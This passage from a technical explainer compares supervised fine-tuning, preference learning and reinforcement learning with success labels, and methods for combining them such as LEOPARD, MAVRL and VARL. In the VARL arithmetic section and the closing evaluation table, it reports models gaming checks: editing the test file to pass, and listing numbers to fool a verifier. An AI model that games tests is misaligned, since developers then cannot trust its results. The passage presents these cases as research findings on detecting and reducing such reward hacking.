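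The general reasoning scores may also partly measure whether the model follows the answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in which most questions have ten options, the model scored 9.2 before training, 45.7 after reinforcement learning, and 1.1 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions. Guessing would give about 10, so a score of 1.1 probably means the scoring program couldn't find an answer in most of the model's responses.

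Larger datasets also contain more ways of solving a problem. Hou and colleagues used another model to label the methods in the solutions and found 138, many of them rare. Models trained on more attempts used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them. In a simplified theoretical model, Hou and colleagues prove that SFT generalizes to methods that are common enough in its data, while reinforcement learning generalizes to all of them. The reinforcement learning result relies partly on a starting policy that doesn't favour any correct method, whereas a real language model favours some over others.

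Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning on arithmetic and mathematics tasks made models use their most successful reasoning patterns more often, while the success rate of each pattern often stayed about the same. Suppose a policy has one method that works 80% of the time and another that works 20% of the time, and it uses the better one on 30% of problems. Its pass rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%. Always using the better method would raise this to 80% without improving either method.

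*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) makes a similar argument about data and proposes filtering the SFT data to close the gap in vision-language models.

### Learning a new task without forgetting old ones

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that some comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, rather than whether it gains new ones that transfer. A model could do well on such a comparison simply by changing very little.

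*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that forgetting depends on how far the policy moves. For both SFT and reinforcement learning, the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicted how much earlier ability the models lost. The researchers then used science questions to test whether reinforcement learning moved the policy less than SFT because it trains on on-policy data or because it learns from failures.

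| | Learns from negative examples | Doesn't use negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy responses | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Offline responses | SimPO | SFT |

Both on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the offline methods with a much smaller KL divergence. Negative examples don't explain the difference, since REINFORCE had a smaller divergence than SimPO. The losses within each column aren't identical, but this is still one of the clearer comparisons for separating the effect of the responses' source from the effect of using failures.

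The 2.5-hours example shows why on-policy training might change the policy less. If the policy fits its own successes, its KL divergence from the starting policy (with the new policy first) is −ln 0.30 = 1.20, the smallest possible for any policy that is always correct. If it fits the demonstration of a, the divergence is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. Both policies have a pass rate of 100%, but the demonstration also changes which correct answer the policy writes. That extra change is useful if the clear answer is worth having.

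*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning in experiments with language models, although the direction of the KL divergence might suggest the opposite. SFT minimizes the divergence with the target distribution as the first argument, and regularized reinforcement learning minimizes it with the policy as the first argument. According to the paper, one would intuitively expect reinforcement learning to forget more, because its objective lets the policy concentrate on one mode (a cluster of likely responses) and abandon others.

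In experiments on this discrepancy with simple bell-shaped distributions, SFT could forget less when the starting policy had a single mode. When the starting policy had several modes, reinforcement learning preserved the old ones better. The second case is probably closer to a language model with many abilities. Which method forgets less therefore depends on the starting policy.

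## Combining the signals in one training process

Developers don't have to choose a single signal. They can train on demonstrations, preference pairs and success labels one after another, fit one reward model to several kinds of feedback, or put the signals into one objective for the policy. (Hybrid Post-Training, which picks SFT or GRPO for each question, lies between training in sequence and using one objective.)

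### Training in sequence

Language-model developers usually start with SFT, then train on preference pairs and finish with success labels, as in the Tülu 3 recipe. SFT teaches the policy the form of a good response and raises its pass rate. Preference training then makes the policy favor the better responses among those it can already write. Success labels come last, when the policy solves enough tasks to provide successes to reinforce. The policy produced by each stage serves as the next stage's starting point, reference policy and source of samples.

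In theory, it makes no difference whether preferences or success labels come first. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If each stage uses the previous stage's policy as its reference, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{final}}(y)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\times e^{r_{\text{pref}}(y)/\beta_1}\times e^{r_{\text{succ}}(y)/\beta_2}$$

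and the last two factors can go in either order. SFT is different because, if it runs to convergence, it replaces the policy's probabilities with the experts' instead of multiplying them.

Suppose experts answer the 2.5-hours question with $a$ 70% of the time, $b$ 20% of the time and the mistake $c$ 10% of the time. The preference stage assigns a reward of 1 to $a$ and 0 to everything else, with $\beta_1=1$. The last stage uses the success labels as rewards, with $\beta_2=0.5$.

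| Order of training | a | b | c | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, preferences, success labels | 0.899 | 0.095 | 0.006 | 99.4% |
| SFT, success labels, preferences | 0.899 | 0.095 | 0.006 | 99.4% |
| Preferences, success labels, SFT | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 90.0% |

Putting SFT last brings back the experts' mistakes and undoes the extra preference for a. A brief SFT stage would undo less.

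With limited samples, the order of the other two stages can matter too. Success labels provide little information when the policy almost never succeeds. A later stage can also degrade what the policy learned in an earlier one. In the exact calculation, success labels leave the ratio of a to b unchanged because both responses pass, but training a network with shared parameters may change it.

A fixed sequence may also improve a policy less than a flexible one, since Hybrid Post-Training did better than SFT followed by GRPO in Lv and colleagues' tests.

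SFT can make the starting point worse. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 25,000 popular human-written stories from Reddit. The model's win rate against human stories fell, and its stories lost coherence and got stuck in loops. The researchers suspect compounding errors of the kind that Ross and colleagues described. They skipped SFT before reinforcement learning on a bug-fixing task because the demonstrations contained only corrected code, without reasoning.

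### One reward model for demonstrations and preferences

A reward model can learn from demonstrations and comparisons together. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to Christiano and colleagues' method:

1. Train the policy to imitate an expert's recorded games.
2. Run the policy and have an annotator compare pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
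3. Optionally, pair the policy's clips with clips from the demonstrations and mark the expert's as preferred.
4. Train the reward model on all the pairs.
5. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, collect new comparisons, and repeat from step 4.

The demonstrations bring the policy to parts of the game where comparisons are informative, and step 3 turns them into additional comparison pairs without extra work for the annotator. The demonstrations also stay in the policy's training data throughout.

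In most of the experiments, a program with access to the game's true score replaced the annotator. With up to 6,800 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in at least seven of nine games. Demonstrations helped greatly in four games, mostly ones that require a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

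Adding a signal lowered performance when the signal was poor. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively badly, demonstrations lowered the score. In Breakout, the automatic pairs from step 3 hurt performance because the experts never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel behind the wall. In Private Eye, comparisons made the policy much worse than imitation unless the automatic pairs were included. Human annotators also did clearly worse than the program in three games. They tended to favour clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring, and the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive behaviour.

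Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, designed a method for robots called DemPref. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the gripper's distance from the goal. If $w$ is the set of weights and $\Phi$ gives a trajectory's total for each feature, then

$$P(w\mid\text{data})\propto\exp\Big(\beta_D\sum_i w\cdot\Phi(\text{demonstration}_i)\Big)\times\prod_j P(\text{choice}_j\mid w)$$

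This is an approximation, because the demonstration term omits a normalizing factor that also depends on $w$. The order of the evidence doesn't affect the posterior, but starting with demonstrations lets the system choose more informative comparisons, because it selects trajectories whose comparison should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. More demonstrations did not always help, and three were worse than one for the arm, which is hard to control well.

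The effects of bad demonstrations accumulate. In the earlier example with three candidate reward functions, each mistaken demonstration of c makes R3, which rewards plausible answers, about 2.7 times as likely relative to R1, which rewards correct ones. Each comparison in which a judge prefers b to c cancels exactly one such demonstration.

In Palan and colleagues' user study, 15 people trained a physical robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. Significantly more of them thought the robot trained with comparisons did the task better. They didn't rate that system as easier to use, though, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each new pair. The researchers had picked the two amounts of feedback to give similar accuracy in simulation, so the difference probably reflects how hard people found it to steer the arm.

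### When adding a signal helps

In later experiments, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated more kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such descriptions. They trained a separate reward model on each kind and averaged the models' scores. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, averaging worked as well as the best single kind. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, it worked no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

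Averaging the rewards from separately trained models is risky because the models can use different scales. Suppose one model gives a and b rewards of 2 and 1, while another gives them 3 and 8. The average is higher for b only because the second model uses a larger scale.

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid this by fitting one reward model to all the feedback at once. Their method, LEOPARD, treats a demonstration as a choice over the trajectories that the policy has actually produced:

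$$P(\text{demonstration chosen})=\frac{e^{\beta r(\text{demonstration})}}{e^{\beta r(\text{demonstration})}+\sum_{y\in\text{policy's attempts}}e^{\beta r(y)}}$$

This is reward-rational choice with a choice set small enough to compute over. With only one competing attempt, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model. LEOPARD can also use examples of what not to do and rankings among demonstrations.

On four simulated tasks, LEOPARD did much better than training a reward model on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards. On Half Cheetah, for example, it scored 5,650, compared with 1,540 for the best sequential version. But the sequential method also used a different loss for the demonstrations. When both methods had only demonstrations, LEOPARD scored 5,020 and the other method scored 1,790. Most of the advantage on this task therefore seems to come from the loss rather than from using the signals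 together.

A fairer test of combining signals keeps LEOPARD's loss fixed and varies the feedback. The mixture in the table uses half as many preferences as the preference-only runs and half as many demonstrations as the demonstration-only runs.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
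| Half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |

The mixture beat preferences on every task but beat demonstrations on only two, and both of those leads are uncertain. On Half Cheetah, the lead is 630 points, with a standard error of about 680. These results are decent evidence that a mixture is safer than preferences alone, but not that it beats good demonstrations.

LEOPARD also assumes that a demonstration is better than anything the policy does throughout training. This becomes false once the policy outperforms the expert, as policies did in Enduro.

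*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from preferences, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. One network estimates the reward and its uncertainty, and each kind of feedback has its own likelihood. The training objective sums the log-likelihoods, with penalties that keep the estimates consistent. On a small grid with a cliff, this method scored 100 and averaging separate reward models scored 55, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward.

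For a two-point rating, MAVRL's likelihood is $\sigma(r-\text{cutoff})$, the same formula used for the noisy success label in the earlier example. The five-point ratings were the closest signal to success labels in the experiments.

With the full amount of each kind of feedback, using all four kinds gave the best or nearly the best result in four of six environments. That isn't surprising, since the policy had more data. The researchers then fixed the total number of examples, at 64 for the grids and 256 for Lunar Lander, and searched for a good way to divide them among the four kinds.

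| Feedback | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 59.0 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 47.5 |
| Demonstrations | 45.4 | 60.7 | 45.0 | 115.7 |
| Ratings | 61.6 | 64.7 | 59.2 | 56.6 |
| Preferences and demonstrations | 67.5 | 60.0 | 55.9 | 94.0 |
| Demonstrations and ratings | 99.1 | 88.2 | 55.5 | 101.4 |
| All four | 61.9 | 52.9 | 46.3 | 112.4 |

Demonstrations and ratings worked well together on the cliff and sparse grids. Baur and colleagues found that demonstrations determine the reward along the expert's path but leave it undetermined in most other situations, whereas ratings reliably identify the goal. Dividing the same budget among all four kinds of signal did worse than preferences alone or ratings alone on the sparse and trap grids, probably because there were too few examples of each kind. On the cliff grid, it did about as well as either. On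 Lunar Lander, no combination beat demonstrations alone.

These are equal numbers of examples, so a demonstration counts the same as a comparison here, although it usually takes a person much longer to provide.

The noise levels that Baur and colleagues assume act much like weights, since a comparison from a supposedly reliable judge counts for more. Their claim that the method removes the need to choose how much each signal should count is therefore true only of explicit weights. To test the effect of wrong assumptions, they made one kind of feedback much noisier than assumed. A reward model trained on all four kinds kept at least 90% of its performance when the preferences, ratings or stops were noisy, but only 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse grid when the demonstrations were.

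### Rewarding correct answers that resemble demonstrations

Instead of inferring a reward from demonstrations, a developer can use them to decide which correct answers deserve the most reward. Damani and colleagues do this by combining a verifier with adversarial imitation. Their discriminator is a network that estimates the probability $D$ that a response came from the demonstrations rather than from the policy. The method, VARL, repeats four steps:

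1. Sample responses from the policy and check them with the verifier.
2. Train the discriminator to tell the demonstrations from the policy's correct responses.
3. Give each failed response a reward of 0 and each correct response a reward of $D$.
4. Update the policy with GRPO and a KL penalty.

Suppose experts answer the 2.5-hours question with a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time. A third of the starting policy's correct responses are a, and two-thirds are b. If the discriminator is ideal and sees equal numbers from each source, the rewards are

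$$D(a)=\frac{0.80}{0.80+0.33}=0.71,\qquad D(b)=\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.67}=0.23$$

and both wrong answers get 0. A REINFORCE update with these rewards raises a's score by 0.059 and b's by 0.023, and lowers c's by 0.058 and d's by 0.023. Success labels alone would raise b twice as much as a. When the policy's correct responses match the experts' mixture, $D$ is 0.5 for both, and the reward no longer favours either.

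The expected reward is the pass rate times the average $D$ among correct responses, here 0.30 × 0.39 = 0.117. Damani and colleagues argue that this puts correctness first, because a wrong response gets zero reward. But the policy can still trade some accuracy for style. A method that passes half the time with $D=0.5$ gets an average reward of 0.25, while one that passes 90% of the time with $D=0.2$ gets 0.18.

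They tested VARL on three tasks with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Task | Verifier or judge alone | Demonstrations alone | VARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Python bugs | High accuracy, but rewrote whole programs | Small edits, but little gain in accuracy | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with small edits |
| Writing stories | Highest win rate, but a narrow range of styles | Little or no improvement in quality | Win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, with more varied styles |
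| Arithmetic with an editable test | Cheated by changing the test | Little cheating, but little gain in accuracy | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with about 1% cheating |

In the story task, the reward came from a language model that compared each story with a human one, so the task combines demonstrations with preferences rather than success labels. A different, stronger model judged the final results. Training on the reward alone gave a slightly higher win rate than VARL, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

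In the arithmetic task, the model had to return both its solution and the test file, so it could pass by editing the test. OpenAI's o4-mini model generated the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Training on the test result alone can quickly make such a trick common, as in the earlier example of an exploited verifier.

A KL penalty didn't prevent the cheating. The researchers ran SFT and then reinforcement learning with no penalty and with two penalty strengths, and the model cheated more than 96% of the time in all three cases. They suggest that a cheating response can reuse many of the same tokens as an honest one, so a penalty summed over tokens is nearly the same for both.

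The discriminator scores the whole response. If cheating makes up 90% of the policy's passing responses but only 10% of the demonstrations, an ideal discriminator gives cheating 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.10 and honest solutions 0.90, so honest solutions earn nine times as much reward. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly after about 30 training steps and then fell almost to zero. The theory predicts a smaller drop, because an ideal discriminator stops penalizing cheating once it is as common as in the demonstrations. The 1% result might therefore not hold with other data.

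Adding the label and $D$ instead of multiplying them made little difference for bug fixing, but it worked much worse in the arithmetic task, because a response that passed by cheating still received the verifier's full point.

The developer also has to choose the discriminator's input. For stories, the input was short descriptions of plot, style and tone. When given the full text instead, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training. VARL also needs both a verifier and a fair number of demonstrations, and adversarial training can be unstable.

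### Learning from a robot's failures

A failed robot attempt often contains useful actions. Physical Intelligence uses them by training a policy that takes a binary advantage label as an extra input. A separate network learns from successes and failures to estimate how well an attempt is going. An action gets a positive label if it improves the robot's prospects by more than a threshold and a negative label otherwise. The policy learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label, using ordinary supervised learning. In use, the engineer sets the label to positive.

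Suppose a robot's estimated chance of putting a cup on a shelf is 50% before it grasps the cup, 80% afterwards and 10% once it has dropped it. With a threshold of zero for the change in this estimate, the grasp gets a positive label even though the attempt failed, and the drop gets a negative one. Filtering out failures would discard the whole attempt, and conditioning on the final result would mark both actions as part of a failure. Operator corrections can go into the same dataset with positive labels.

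The labels are only as accurate as the estimates they are based on. If the network overestimates how promising a clumsy grasp is, the policy will learn to repeat it. A binary label also doesn't distinguish a small improvement from a large one.

Robometer, the reward model by Liang and colleagues, combines the signals before any policy is trained. It learns from failed attempts through comparisons, so no one has to rate how close each attempt came to success. It learns to recognize when a task is finished from labeled expert videos.

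### Checking a combination

A developer can check a combined policy against all three signals, including any that weren't used to train it. To do this, the developer has to keep some tasks, comparisons and demonstrations out of training. The table shows the scores for several policies on the 2.5-hours question. It assumes that experts write response a 80% of the time and response b 20%, that judges rank the responses in the order a, b, c, d, and that ties count as half a win.

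| Policy | Pass rate | Win rate against the starting policy | Average loss on expert responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 50% | 2.16 |
| Trained on one pair, with brevity as its only parameter | 11% | 48% | 2.84 |
| Fitted to its own successes | 100% | 85% | 0.96 |
| Fitted to the demonstrations | 100% | 92% | 0.50 |
| Always writes a | 100% | 95% | infinite |
| Lists every number up to 1,000 | 100% | 10% | infinite |

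The last row assumes a verifier that only searches for "150" and judges who rate the list as no better than nonsense. The policy in that row has a perfect pass rate, but its win rate shows that it is exploiting the verifier. The policy that always writes a has the same pass rate and the same infinite loss, yet it is the best policy in the table. A high loss on demonstrations therefore doesn't prove that training has damaged a policy, since the policy may have dropped the experts' weaker answers.

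The loss is also hard to calculate when a policy reasons before it answers but the demonstrations contain no reasoning. A developer can compare measurable features instead. Damani and colleagues measured the size of edits for bug fixes and 15 features of stories, such as tone and pacing.

To test whether each signal is worth its cost, the developer can remove one at a time and spend the money on the others. At GDPval's prices, $36,100 buys 100 demonstrations, 410 comparisons, or 50 demonstrations and 205 comparisons. All three versions need the same amount of tuning, and each needs several training runs because differences as small as LEOPARD's lead on Half Cheetah can easily be due to chance. If the mixture doesn't beat the better single signal on any score that matters, the developer should buy only that signal.

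Average scores can hide conflicts, so it also helps to look for individual tasks on which the signals disagree:

- If an expert's demonstration fails the verifier, either the expert made a mistake or the verifier is wrong. A person should check before the example goes into SFT.
- If judges prefer a failed response to a successful one, they may be rewarding style, or the successful response may have exploited the verifier.
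- If judges regularly prefer the policy's responses to the expert's, the developer should stop using pairs that automatically mark the expert's response as better.

Sometimes two signals conflict even though neither is mistaken. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that human annotators penalized the character's death, which did not lower the game's score. More data can't resolve such a conflict, so the developer has to decide which goal the policy should pursue.
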